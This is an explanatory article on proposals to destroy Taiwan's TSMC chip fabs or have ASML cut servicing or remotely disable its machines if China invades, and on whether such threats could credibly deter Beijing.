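# Threats to destroy TSMC's chip plants or withdraw ASML's servicing if China attacks Taiwan, and whether they are credible

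## What are the two threats, and what would make them deter?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a contract manufacturer that makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips, including most of those that train and run American AI systems. Most of its factories are on Taiwan, which the People's Republic of China claims and refuses to rule out taking by force. Since 2021, some American strategists and former officials have argued that this concentration could help prevent a war if China's leaders expected that they would not capture any working chip factories by invading.

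The first threat is to destroy TSMC's factories, or enough of the machinery inside them, once an invasion begins. The second is that ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most important machines, would stop maintaining them and might switch them off remotely, so that whoever held the factories could not run them for long.

### What TSMC and ASML each supply

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, which in a modern plant are discs 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch that pattern into the material underneath and add the next layer. A leading-edge chip, one made with the newest and finest processes, goes through this cycle dozens of times over several months. Finer patterns fit more transistors onto a chip and cut the electricity each one uses. AI needs enormous amounts of computing power, or compute,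 so its chips are made with some of the finest processes.

The step that projects the pattern is called lithography, and the wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older type, use wavelengths down to 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. A fab that has only DUV machines can still print quite fine patterns by exposing one layer several times. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) concedes that Chinese engineers have taken this technique further than many outsiders expected. But every extra exposure adds cost and error, and TSMC relies on EUV for all its newest processes.

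Only ASML makes EUV machines. China is developing its own but remains far behind (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). One Chinese start-up has shown a prototype EUV light source with an output of 15 watts, compared with several hundred watts for the sources in ASML's production machines. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* puts the prototype years from viability. ASML also sells servicing, which covers the spare parts, repairs, software updates and engineers that keep a machine running. Servicing and upgrading machines that customers already had brought in €8.2 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025.

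An AI accelerator, a chip designed for AI calculations such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, depends on both companies. Nvidia owns no fabs. It sends a design to TSMC, which prints the processor on ASML's machines and then joins it to memory chips from other manufacturers in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC does much of that packaging too, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* (2026) reports that AI demand for both advanced processes and packaging was still outrunning supply in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*, the company's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes brought in 36% and 24% of its wafer revenue. (The nanometre figures are names for generations of process and no longer measure anything on the chip.)

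TSMC's share of the world's chips depends on what one counts. Donald Trump was wrong to say on December 4, 2026 that it makes almost all of them. News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world's chips* (2026) gives the counterexamples of Micron, which makes its own memory chips, and GlobalFoundries, which shipped the equivalent of 2.3 million wafers in 2025 against TSMC's 15 million. Among contract manufacturers, TSMC had 75% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, while Samsung had 6% and China's SMIC had 5%. TSMC's share is higher for advanced chips. Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade and Economic Relations* (2026) reports that about 90% of advanced chips come from Taiwan, and Klingler-Vidra's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (2026) says TSMC alone makes more than 90% of the most advanced.

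The 90% figure holds only for a narrow definition of "advanced". TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) counted every process from 16 nanometres down, put Taiwan's share of that capacity at 66% and projected a fall to 55% by 2027. TSMC is also not always first to market. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market before TSMC, in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). The narrow definition is the relevant one for AI accelerators, because a 16-nanometre fab cannot replace a 3-nanometre fab.

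### From silicon shield to broken nest

The idea that chips protect Taiwan is older than TSMC's lead. The journalist Craig Addison named it the "silicon shield" in the *International Herald Tribune* in September 2000, when Taiwan was the third-largest producer of information technology hardware. Addison (2000) argued in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* that an attack on Taiwanese firms would indirectly hurt IBM, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Cisco, which bought their parts there. He compared Taiwan to Kuwait, where he believed the United States and its allies had fought in 1991 mainly to protect the supply of oil, and concluded that American intervention over Taiwan was "highly probable". A longer version, published in the Taipei Times (2001) the following May, called it "certain".

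In Addison's argument, the silicon shield works because the plants are intact and other countries want to keep them that way, so the argument doesn't call for destroying them. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) illustrates a weakness of the shield with a hypothetical. If TSMC could make leading-edge chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China could seize the fabs, run them and jump to the technological frontier. The fabs give China one more reason to take Taiwan, as well as giving outsiders a reason to defend it. Both threats are meant to remove China's added reason to attack.

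These threats also weaken, at least a little, the deterrent effect of possible US intervention. If the United States would fight for Taiwan because it needs the fabs, a plan to wreck them in the opening days gives it less reason to fight.

### How a fab could stop working for an occupier

An occupying army could find itself with a dead fab for any of five reasons, and each depends on a different person's decision.

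- Taiwan demolishes its own plants. McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, proposed that Taipei promise this in advance. It need not mean levelling buildings, because wrecking the EUV machines would be enough to end leading-edge production.
- The United States destroys them, by air strike, missile or sabotage, with Taipei's consent or without it.
- Someone disables the machines remotely, by a command sent from elsewhere. The press calls this a kill switch. McKinney cites a Bloomberg report of May 2024 that ASML can do it to its EUV machines.
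- ASML and other suppliers withdraw their servicing. The machines go on working at first and then fail as parts wear out and faults go unrepaired.
- The war does it. Shells and power cuts could stop a fab that nobody had chosen to target, and so could a blockade, since Taiwan imports almost 98% of its energy, by the Congressional Research Service's figure. Staff may flee. Japanese chemicals and American design software may stop arriving whatever ASML does.

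The last of these is important to the argument, even though nobody makes it as a threat. If Beijing already expects the fighting to cause certain damage, threatening that same damage gives it no additional reason not to attack.

### Punishment, denial and plain demolition

Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an attack by threatening harm that would follow even if it succeeded, such as sanctions on China after it had taken Taipei. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to achieve its aim, for example through a visible ability to sink an invasion fleet. McKinney and Harris chose punishment because they thought denial was becoming unachievable, since the Chinese military could probably overrun Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections had told them that China aimed to finish the job in 14 hours and expected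 American and Japanese forces to need 24 to respond. That is one person's account of what China's planners aim for, and what they could actually do may be quite different.

Destroying the fabs can count as either denial or punishment, depending on what China wants. If China wants the fabs for itself, their loss denies it part of what it invaded for, although it would still have the island. If China mainly wants to go on buying chips, or products that contain them, the loss is a punishment, and it would hurt even a government that never wanted to seize the fabs. The 2021 article describes the idea as punishment, but by 2024 McKinney was writing of denying China something it values and of making sure that it "only stands to lose".

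A government can also wreck a plant simply to keep it from the enemy after deterrence has failed. Dutch engineers did this to oil wells and refineries in the East Indies in 1942 as Japanese forces closed in. The demolitions made the oil harder to use but did not stop the invasion. A secret plan to blow up the fabs would serve the same purpose. It might be sensible if it kept leading-edge compute out of Chinese hands during a long war, but it cannot influence Beijing's decision to attack if Beijing doesn't know about it.

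### A simple model of Beijing's choice

The argument is easier to follow with the terms written out. Suppose China attacks if

V + (1 − q)F − qK − C > S

Here V is the political value to Beijing of taking Taiwan, F is the value of capturing working fabs, and K is the harm to China if the fabs stop. C is the other losses and risks of war, including the risk of fighting the United States. S is the value of leaving things as they are, and q is Chinese leaders' estimate of the chance that the fabs stop. The model simplifies how real leaders reason. It assumes that an attack would take the island, and C includes any doubt about that.

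Collecting the terms in q gives a more useful form. China attacks if

V + F − C − S > q(F + K)

War alone would put q at q₀. A threat that raises it further, to q₁, makes an attack less attractive by (q₁ − q₀)(F + K). The F term is denial of a prize, and the K term is punishment. If q₀ is already close to 1, even a sincere threat adds almost no deterrence.

An example with invented numbers shows how narrow the range in which a threat deters can be. Let V be 50, F 10, K 20, C 30 and S 5. China then attacks if it estimates q to be below 25/30, or about 0.83. If it expects war alone to stop the fabs with probability 0.5, it attacks, but a threat that raised its estimate to 0.9 would prevent the war. If its estimate is already 0.9 without the threat, the threat changes nothing, because China would not have attacked anyway. If V is 60, China attacks even when it is certain that the fabs will stop.

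That last case underlies the common objection that China wanted Taiwan long before anyone made chips there, so chips cannot decide whether it invades. McKinney replies that China has still not invaded because the costs have outweighed the benefits for 75 years, and that the fabs are now part of that balance. The model supports this reply up to a point, because F and K only have to match what is left of V after subtracting C and S. That remainder could be small even for a government that cares about Taiwan more than almost anything else, but the model cannot show whether it is small for Beijing.

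The remainder may be growing. McKinney and Harris argue that China's military modernisation keeps lowering the cost of action, C. They also think the "cost of restraint", meaning how hard the status quo is to live with, is rising for Beijing as Taiwanese identity moves away from the mainland, so S is falling. Both changes would make war more likely even if nothing happened to the fabs.

K and F can also change. American export controls, which limit the chips that China may buy, have already cut it off from part of what the fabs make. McKinney points out that this shrinks K, because China has less left to lose in a war. If Chinese firms fail to find substitutes, F also grows, because capturing the fabs starts to look like the only way to catch up.

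The sharpest disagreement is over q₀. Pham and Scholten hold that the supply chain behind TSMC deters an invasion, because no single country can supply everything a leading-edge fab needs and an invader would cut itself off from the rest. On that view, q₀ is high and explosives are unnecessary. McKinney thinks Chinese engineers, given time, would probably get captured machines running well enough. The two positions are partly compatible because q does not specify how long after an invasion it applies. A fab might be almost certain to stand idle a year after an invasion and quite likely to be producing something ten years after it. Beijing's patience therefore matters as much as ASML's spare parts, and demolition adds most to deterrence if Beijing is willing to wait years for production.

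### Ability, willingness and being believed

A threat is credible to the extent that the other side believes it can and will be carried out. For these threats to be credible, someone must be able to stop the fabs in the time available, the same people must be willing to do it when China attacks, and Beijing must believe both beforehand.

Let a be the chance that the means work and w the chance that those who control them go ahead, both as Beijing sees it. If war damage is a separate matter, then

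q₁ = q₀ + (1 − q₀)aw

With q₀ at 0.5, a at 0.8 and w at 0.5, q₁ is 0.7, below the 0.83 needed in the example above. For q₁ to reach that level, Beijing would have to put the chance of the threat succeeding, aw, at two in three. A low value for either factor lowers the product, so even a perfect kill switch adds no deterrence if the government holding it would never use it.

The particular difficulty is showing a willingness to carry out the threat. By the time anyone has to do so, it has failed to deter the attack, and carrying it out would only do harm. Taiwan would be damaging an industry whose 2024 revenue was over $165 billion, equal to about a fifth of the island's GDP, according to the International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide*. One of McKinney and Harris's two inspirations was Liu Cixin's Chinese science fiction novel *The Dark Forest*, in which Earth holds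 off an alien invasion by threatening to expose both worlds to destruction. The plot depends on whether the aliens believe that the person in control of the threat would carry it out. McKinney thinks that involving ASML and the Dutch government makes the threat more credible. They would not be wrecking their own country's main industry, but they would also be further from the war and have less at stake, which could make them slower to act.

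A threat can deter even if it is a bluff, as long as Beijing believes it, and a real capability does not deter if Beijing doubts it. Beijing must also believe that the fabs will keep running and selling chips if it holds back. If it expects to lose access to Taiwan's chips whether it attacks or not, losing them is no longer a penalty for attacking. McKinney and Harris therefore paired their threat with a proposal to make the status quo easier for China to accept.

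## Who has threatened to destroy the fabs, and is it anyone's policy?

No government has announced that it would destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded Taiwan. The suggestion has come from two academics, a former US national security adviser, a congressman who said he was only describing the idea, and a former Pentagon official who has since returned to run defence policy. The academics wanted Taiwan to destroy the fabs itself. Most of the later talk has been about the United States destroying them, and that change matters a great deal in Taiwan.

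### The 2021 proposal

McKinney and Harris published their "broken nest" article in November 2021 in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. It became the college's most downloaded paper of the year, according to the trade publication DatacenterDynamics. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest.

McKinney and Harris begin their argument with the threat Washington already makes, that it might fight. Harry Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in June 1950, and Bill Clinton sent two carrier groups to the area more than 40 years later. Both could do so because American forces were clearly superior. But Clinton's deployment also led Chinese leaders to spend heavily on missiles that can hit carriers, and McKinney and Harris thought that American superiority had gone by 2021. A threat that rests on it could then backfire,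 because Chinese leaders might reasonably attack if they had intelligence that the United States would stay out, or would fight and lose. Threatening to bomb the Chinese mainland would be no better, because Beijing has good reason to doubt that an American president would escalate that far. Restoring the old balance would take an arms race that the United States could not easily win.

They therefore looked for penalties that did not require American forces to fight. Most of the work would come before any invasion. Taiwan would buy sea mines, mobile rockets and truck-mounted anti-ship missiles, and prepare its 23.5 million people to resist an occupation. Its leaders would publicly vow never to let the chip industry fall into an enemy's hands. The United States and its allies would offer refuge to Taiwan's chip engineers and plan their rapid evacuation with Taipei, so that an occupier would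 lack skilled staff as well as machines.

McKinney and Harris suggested that "an automatic mechanism" could trigger the fabs' destruction once an invasion was confirmed, though they gave no design for it. Automation would take the decision away from a leader who might hesitate, but somebody would still have to decide whether a blockade or the seizure of a small outlying island counted as an invasion. The mechanism could also go off by mistake and wreck the fabs in peacetime. McKinney later gave "the avoidance of accidental triggering" as one advantage of disabling the machines remotely instead.

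McKinney and Harris also proposed that Taiwan aim cruise and ballistic missiles at fabs on the mainland, including SMIC's in Shanghai, while the United States, South Korea and others cut off chip exports to China under sanctions prepared in advance. Chinese plants made only 6% of the chips China used in 2020, so they expected its high-tech industries to halt in the middle of a war. They suggested hinting that Japan, South Korea and Australia would be free to build nuclear weapons. They wrote that these punishments might be enough together, though none would be alone.

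The other half of the plan was to reassure Beijing that holding back would not mean losing Taiwan for good. Washington would restate that Taiwan's status is undetermined and that it has no plans to support independence, while still opposing any use of force. It could also give up some vulnerable bases in Japan, but only after the new deterrent was in place, in case Beijing saw an opening. In a March 2022 Army War College podcast about McKinney and Harris's article, Roger Cliff, a research professor at the college, agreed with an earlier critic, Eric Chan of the US Air Force, that these reassurances were already American policy and so offered Beijing nothing new. That criticism is fair about the statements, but a withdrawal from bases in Japan would have been new. It is also the part that would most worry America's allies.

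The article cites Sweden as a precedent. During the Second World War, Sweden threatened to wreck the iron ore mines that supplied German industry, and Germany never invaded. But Germany could also buy the ore for most of the war, so it is hard to say how much the threat contributed. McKinney and Harris similarly wanted China to keep its supplies for as long as it held back. But Sweden could have reopened its mines after a war, whereas Taiwan would be wrecking machines that only ASML can replace.

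Critics doubted that Taiwan would destroy its own fabs. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objected that the threat was against Taiwan's own assets, rather than the enemy's as is normal in deterrence. It added that Taiwan would need advanced chips for its missiles during the war, and would have to justify under the law of armed conflict firing on civilian factories in Shanghai. McKinney and Harris conceded that making the threat credible would be "a major challenge" and that the Taiwanese would have "grave concerns".

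In their plan, Taiwan carries out the threat. Some readers missed this, partly because the article says the United States and Taiwan should plan together. Army Technology's *US Won't Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*, for example, described the plan as a recommendation that the United States make the threat. But the strategy depends on the United States doing nothing that Chinese leaders would regard as an act of war, and bombing Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters, during a Chinese landing would be very hard to reconcile with that.

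### O'Brien, Moulton and Colby

Robert O'Brien was Donald Trump's national security adviser until January 2021. At a Richard Nixon Foundation conference on 10 November 2022, he said that capturing the fabs intact would give China a monopoly over chips stronger than OPEC's over oil, and that he didn't think "we would ever allow" it. In Doha in March 2023, he told a reporter that the United States and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands".

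O'Brien compared this to Britain's attack on the French fleet in July 1940, after France had surrendered to Germany. The attack killed more than 1,000 sailors from a country that had been Britain's ally a few weeks earlier. The headline of Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades* (2023) was stronger than his remarks in the interview. Asked whether the plants would really be gone, he replied, "I can't imagine they'd be intact," but he never said that a plan existed.

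Like the demolition of the East Indies oil wells, the attack on the French fleet was meant to deny something to an enemy, not to deter one. The comparison also implies that Taiwan would be a defeated friend whose property a stronger ally destroys without asking. O'Brien later backed away from that implication. According to yam News' *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the debate, he clarified three times that only the Chinese Communist Party would really destroy TSMC.

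At a panel held by the Milken Institute, a California think tank, on 2 May 2023, the host asked how American chip policy could deter China. Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, said that one idea in circulation was to tell China plainly that "if you invade Taiwan, we're gonna blow up TSMC". He added that this was an example, not necessarily the best strategy, and that the Taiwanese "really don't like this idea". Taipei Times (2023), which compared the full video with the version that later spread online, reported that Michèle Flournoy, the Pentagon's policy chief from 2009 to 2012, then called it "a terrible idea" that would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. Moulton answered twice that he was not promoting it, but said that American policymakers were actively debating such things.

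That last remark, if accurate, is the most informative thing he said. It is evidence of a debate in Washington in 2023, but it doesn't show who took part or whether anyone with authority favoured the idea.

Elbridge Colby did favour it. He had helped write the US National Defense Strategy as a Pentagon official in 2017 and 2018, then co-founded a think tank, the Marathon Initiative. When the clip of Moulton reached Twitter, Colby shared it approvingly. The writer Brian Hioe pointed out in *Bad Taiwan Takes* that Colby had shared it from the account of Carl Zha, who was circulating it to persuade people that Taiwan could not rely on the United States. Colby wrote that month that it would be "insane" to let China have TSMC untouched. When it was suggested that Taiwan should decide, he replied that this was "not just a Taiwanese decision".

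According to Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict*, Colby also argued that if Taiwan were unwilling to destroy TSMC, China would think Taiwan lacked resolve and would be more likely to invade. In a post on 24 February 2024, which Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan* reproduces, he wrote, "Disabling or destroying TSMC is table stakes if China is taking over Taiwan." He added that the Taiwanese should realise that this would be the least of their problems.

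None of the three held a post in the executive branch when he spoke. O'Brien and Colby were out of government, and the third was a member of Congress, with no command over the armed forces. Their statements were opinions or predictions and did not commit anyone to act.

### Has anyone in office adopted it?

Colby's return to government made the question more serious because he is now one of the officials best placed to shape any current or future US plan to destroy the fabs. Trump nominated him in December 2024 to be under secretary of defense for policy, and the Senate confirmed him in April 2025. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Elbridge Colby*, he said the job includes writing policy guidance for war plans and reviewing the plans, and he named a rapid Chinese attempt to seize Taiwan as the Pentagon's most pressing scenario.

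He has not publicly repeated the threat in office, as far as is known. At his confirmation hearing in March 2025, senators asked him about some of his old posts, including one saying that Taiwan was "not existential" for America. According to the Taipei Times, he talked about denying China a successful invasion and raising Taiwan's defence spending towards 10% of GDP. A year later he defended the new National Defense Strategy before the same committee. According to Breaking Defense's *Strong and clear but quiet* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, complained that the document did not mention Taiwan, an omission that means it cannot serve as a public warning about the island's fabs.

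Other American officials have given only general warnings. Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026) reports that Raymond Greene, who heads the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy, said in September 2026 that a conflict could cost the world economy more than the Second World War had. Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026) reports that Michael DeSombre, a senior American diplomat, told CNBC in October that strong deterrence and the prospect of severe repercussions would hold Beijing back. Neither man is reported to have said that the United States would destroy the fabs.

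No serving American official appears to have made the threat in 2025 or 2026, though this is hard to confirm. A classified plan could exist, and O'Brien would presumably have known of any that predated 2021. In October 2022 Bloomberg quoted an unnamed American official as saying that worst-case plans included evacuating Taiwan's chip engineers. Evacuation was also part of the broken nest proposal, but a government could want to protect the engineers without wanting to destroy the fabs.

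McKinney wrote in December 2024 that Taiwan's authorities and ASML appeared to have adopted a modified version of his idea and to be advertising it. He based this on the report that ASML could disable its machines remotely and on remarks by Taiwan's technology minister, who had implied that the method would work on machines in Taiwan. This evidence concerns only the ability to disable the machines, and neither the Taiwanese nor the Dutch government has publicly promised to use it.

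### Taiwan's answer

Taiwanese officials had rejected the idea well before Moulton spoke. On 12 October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, the director-general of the National Security Bureau, told legislators that Taiwan's defence plans included neither destroying TSMC nor evacuating its engineers. He argued that neither was needed because TSMC relies on partners abroad, so China might capture the "golden hen" but would get no golden eggs from it. Chiu Kuo-cheng, the defence minister, told Focus Taiwan the same month that none of the armed forces' war games had involved taking the engineers to the United States.

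Chiu was firmer on 8 May 2023, when reporters asked him about Moulton. He said the armed forces exist to protect Taiwan's people, materials and strategic resources, and would not tolerate anyone bombing "this or that". According to Taiwan News, he added that bombing any facility in Taiwan would go beyond the norms of defence, whatever the motive. He was asked about an American attack, but his reasoning would also apply to a demolition by Taiwan's own forces.

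Other ministers played down the American threat. Premier Chen Chien-jen said that the clip had taken Moulton out of context, FTV News (2023) reported, and some legislators from both government and opposition parties thought it might be a Chinese influence operation. Foreign Minister Joseph Wu made a similar point about media outlets that had used the clip to suggest wide American support for bombing TSMC. The government was in an awkward position because it had to tell voters that Washington was not planning to bomb the island's most valuable company, while a former national security adviser had said publicly that the plants would not survive a Chinese takeover.

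### How Beijing used the idea

Within weeks, on 23 December 2021, the website of China's Taiwan Affairs Office ran a full-page rebuttal of the article. McKinney says it drew on quotations from the *China Times*, a Taiwanese newspaper whose owner has extensive business interests on the mainland. At this stage the charge was that American scholars were urging Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) to destroy TSMC.

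In February 2023, Chinese state media began to discuss an alleged Biden administration "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". In March the foreign minister, Qin Gang, asked why the United States claimed to want peace while secretly drawing up such a plan. After O'Brien's remarks, Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, gave him an award, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that honouring such a man proved that her party, the DPP, was selling Taiwan away.

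A current affairs programme on China's Southeast Television posted the Moulton clip on 6 May 2023 on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Moulton accused the Communist Party of selectively cutting his words to divide the United States from Taiwan, but the clip kept his remark that he was giving an example and not necessarily the best strategy. He said repeatedly that he was not promoting the idea later in the discussion, when he answered Flournoy.

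On 15 January 2025, before Colby's confirmation, Chen Binhua of the Taiwan Affairs Office said that some Americans saw TSMC as meat on a chopping block, to be destroyed if they couldn't have it. *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'* (2025), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accurately quoted the words "not just a Taiwanese decision" from Colby's posts and made clear that he was talking about a conflict in the Taiwan Strait.

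More recent Chinese commentary also objects to TSMC's move to America. In August 2026, People's Daily Online's *U.S. pressure threatens Taiwan's chip industry* (2026) attacked Washington for pressing the company to manufacture there. The same month, a Beijing-linked social media account promised that after unification TSMC would control its own business and have access to the mainland market, and that ordinary Taiwanese would share in the gains. The yam News report on those promises opens by telling its Taiwanese readers that the American side has claimed since 2021 that it would destroy TSMC, but later says, correctly, that the 2021 article proposed that Taiwan do it.

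People in Taiwan also helped spread the story. Hioe describes how politicians and commentators in the pan-Blue camp (the parties around the Kuomintang that favour closer ties with China) used the American remarks to argue that Washington is an unreliable ally. Some also alleged that the government had secret plans to evacuate TSMC's staff.

### Does the threat weaken Taiwan's will to resist?

David Sacks argued that threatening to destroy TSMC harms Taiwanese morale in *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 9 May 2023, the day after Chiu's statement. He also thought the threat pointless, because he believed that cutting off foreign supplies would stop the fabs and that China's desire for Taiwan had little to do with chips. His objection about morale doesn't depend on those claims. He argued that TSMC is a source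 of pride as well as income, and that talk of destroying it helps Beijing argue that Washington sees Taiwan as a pawn. People who accept this may come to support politicians who would rather negotiate on China's terms. Those who are told that Taiwan must be destroyed to be saved may also see less point in fighting for it.

This could matter because Taiwanese resistance is part of C, the cost of war to China in the previous section's model of Beijing's choice. With the invented figures from that section, a threat that raises Beijing's estimate of q from 0.5 to 0.7 makes an attack less attractive by 0.2 × 30, or 6. If the same threat discouraged the Taiwanese enough to lower C from 30 to 24, the two effects would cancel out, and any larger fall in C would leave Taiwan less safe than before.

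McKinney replied in 2024 that disinformation had done the damage. He wrote that Chinese propaganda almost always left out that the fabs would be destroyed only in response to an invasion, and that it said the United States would destroy them, although the proposal was for Taiwan to do so. He cited Neal Robbins, writing for the SOAS China Institute in London, who likened the campaign to ones run by secret propaganda units of the Chinese military. McKinney thought the campaign aimed to split Taiwan from the United States and discredit the proposal, and he took the ministers' denunciations of an American plot to bomb TSMC as proof that it had worked.

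The reply is convincing about the article but much less so about what followed. O'Brien did compare Taiwan's fabs to a fleet that Britain sank against its ally's will, and Colby did deny that the decision was Taiwan's alone. A Taiwanese reader could read both statements in full, including the condition about an invasion, and still conclude that some influential Americans would overrule Taipei. Hioe (2025), a critic of Beijing, wrote that Colby's suggestion had caused alarm and anger in Taiwan, and that bombing the island would be an act of war by its own ally. Disinformation had not necessarily fooled the ministers, either. Wu had blamed Chinese "cognitive warfare" for the coverage, and Chen Ming-tong had rejected demolition seven months before the clip appeared.

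McKinney also leaves Sacks's point about the will to fight largely unanswered. Putting Taiwan in charge removes the insult of an ally bombing the island, but the Taiwanese would still be preparing to wreck their own livelihoods in a war that, according to McKinney and Harris, they would probably lose. In their 2021 article, McKinney and Harris acknowledged reports of low morale in Taiwan's armed forces and suggested that "a shock to the status quo" might be just what was needed. Their suggestion, like Colby's claim that readiness to destroy TSMC would demonstrate resolve, is a hope about how people would react.

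Sacks shows that Beijing exploited the idea, which is well documented, but neither he nor McKinney offers survey evidence on whether it made Taiwanese people less willing to fight. The risk to trust is more plausible than the risk to resistance, because the remarks Americans have already made are enough to damage trust. That risk also comes mostly from Americans making the threat, and they could avoid it by leaving the subject to Taipei.

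### What is a disowned threat worth?

For their proposal to work, McKinney and Harris wrote, Chinese leaders "must absolutely believe" that the industry would be destroyed. A public commitment was meant to make the threat more believable, because backing down from a promise to voters would hurt a leader politically. Taiwan's officials have instead told the public that the armed forces protect the fabs, so a president who ordered the fabs destroyed would be breaking a promise.

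Beijing may doubt those denials, since a government with a demolition plan might well deny having one, but no visible preparations contradict them. If Chinese leaders put w, the chance that Taiwan goes through with demolition, at 0.1 instead of the 0.5 used earlier, and keep the chance that the means work at 0.8, then q₁ is 0.54, barely above the 0.5 they would expect from war alone.

The American version of the threat has been disowned less completely. The US government has not made it, but does not seem to have ruled it out. A Chinese planner who has read Colby's posts and knows what job he now holds could reasonably think that the fabs might not survive. Chinese officials have told the Taiwanese that some Americans would rather destroy TSMC than lose it. If China's leaders believe this too, they are already allowing for some of the risk that the threat was meant to create. But propaganda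 written for a Taiwanese audience is weak evidence of what they believe. An American strike would also need a president willing to bomb Taiwan, a partner, even though its defence minister has objected on the record.

Taiwan's government has also warned Beijing that it would gain no working fabs, but without promising to destroy them, as in Chen's line about the golden hen. McKinney thinks such statements come close to inviting China to take TSMC, because the fabs would still be standing for Chinese engineers to restart. Whether he is right depends on whether foreign suppliers would stay away and how well an occupier could manage without them.

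## Could the fabs be destroyed or switched off in time?

Demolishing the fabs or disabling them remotely would require someone to give the order during an invasion and someone else to carry it out while that was still possible. An army that set out to ruin a fab could do it. The difficulty is deciding early enough, on good enough evidence, and getting the order through.

### How long the damage would last

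The building is the easiest part of a fab to replace. It holds a clean room, where filters keep dust away from the wafers, and many hundreds of machines, most of them from a few American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers. After the machines are installed, engineers spend months adjusting them to one another before most of the chips on a wafer work. EUV machines are especially demanding. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) explains that each one has to keep thousands of interdependent processes within tolerances often smaller than an atom. Small errors in temperature, vibration or alignment can spoil the output.

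In Taiwan, TSMC has EUV machines at complexes in Hsinchu, Taichung, Tainan and Kaohsiung, each with several buildings. Its older fabs and packaging plants add more sites. Ending leading-edge production would therefore mean destroying or disabling equipment at several places at about the same time, and at many more if the aim were to end all chipmaking on the island.

The supply of new EUV machines would limit how fast Taiwan could rebuild. An ASML document from spring 2026 listed 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 out of service, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026). Two years earlier, the Taipei Times reported that more than 200 had been shipped. These figures suggest that ASML has shipped at most about 70 a year. The number in Taiwan is not public, but if half of the 314 are there, replacing them would take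 more than two years, even if ASML sent every new machine to Taiwan.

Construction would also take time. TSMC began building its first fab in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. It builds faster in Taiwan, so if Taiwan survived the war, it might have one leading-edge line running again in two or three years. Recovering all of its old capacity would probably take much longer.

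An occupied Taiwan would be far worse off, because the Netherlands does not allow ASML to sell EUV machines to China. The loss would last until Chinese companies could build their own machines. McKinney considers this permanence the main attraction of destroying the fabs. When Gabriel Collins and Andrew Erickson objected that destruction would make the worst outcome even harder to reverse, he replied that this was "exactly the point", since the deterrent is strongest when the invader can expect never to have working fabs.

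Wrecking only the EUV machines would do less damage. TSMC would lose its 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes, which brought in 60% of its wafer revenue in 2025, and everything newer. It could no longer make nearly all of its AI accelerators. But its DUV machines would still work, and its first 7-nanometre process used no EUV. SMIC has also made 7-nanometre chips on DUV machines, although Gilli and colleagues note that the method becomes less competitive at 5 nanometres and below. An occupier would still have a large industry making chips for cars, appliances and many weapons.

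That makes the narrower threat easier to believe, because carrying it out would spare many Taiwanese jobs and much of the world's supply of ordinary chips. But it would also leave China more to capture, so F, the value of capturing working fabs in the earlier model of Beijing's choice, would shrink without falling to zero.

### Who would have to act, and by when

The Chinese analyst who spoke to McKinney and Harris described a plan to finish the invasion in 14 hours. If China managed anything close to that, Taiwan's leaders would have very little time to act before they lost the sites or contact with the people there.

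Outsiders might have longer to disable a fab, because an army that captured one would gain little from it at first. The army would need electricity, chemicals and cooperative staff to run it. It also could not quickly move the EUV machines to the mainland. Each weighs about 180 tonnes and is roughly the size of a school bus, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). ASML says customers cannot move one without its help. An occupier with enough time and engineers might find a way, but probably not in the first week.

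Because the fabs cannot be moved, the United States could still bomb them a month after China had captured them, which Taiwan's government probably could not do. An American strike would not require anyone inside the plants to follow orders, or depend on a government in Taipei that might by then have fled or surrendered.

The politics are much harder. A strike before the capture would mean bombing a partner that was still fighting, probably over its objections, and killing Taiwanese civilians if the workers had not left. A strike afterwards would look less like a betrayal, but Beijing would regard it as an attack on Chinese territory. If the United States were already at war with China, the fabs would be one more target. If it had stayed out, a president would have to start a war with a nuclear power over factories on an island that the United States had already decided not to fight for.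 The American threat is therefore most believable when Beijing already expects to fight American forces, and that expectation is part of C, the other costs of attacking.

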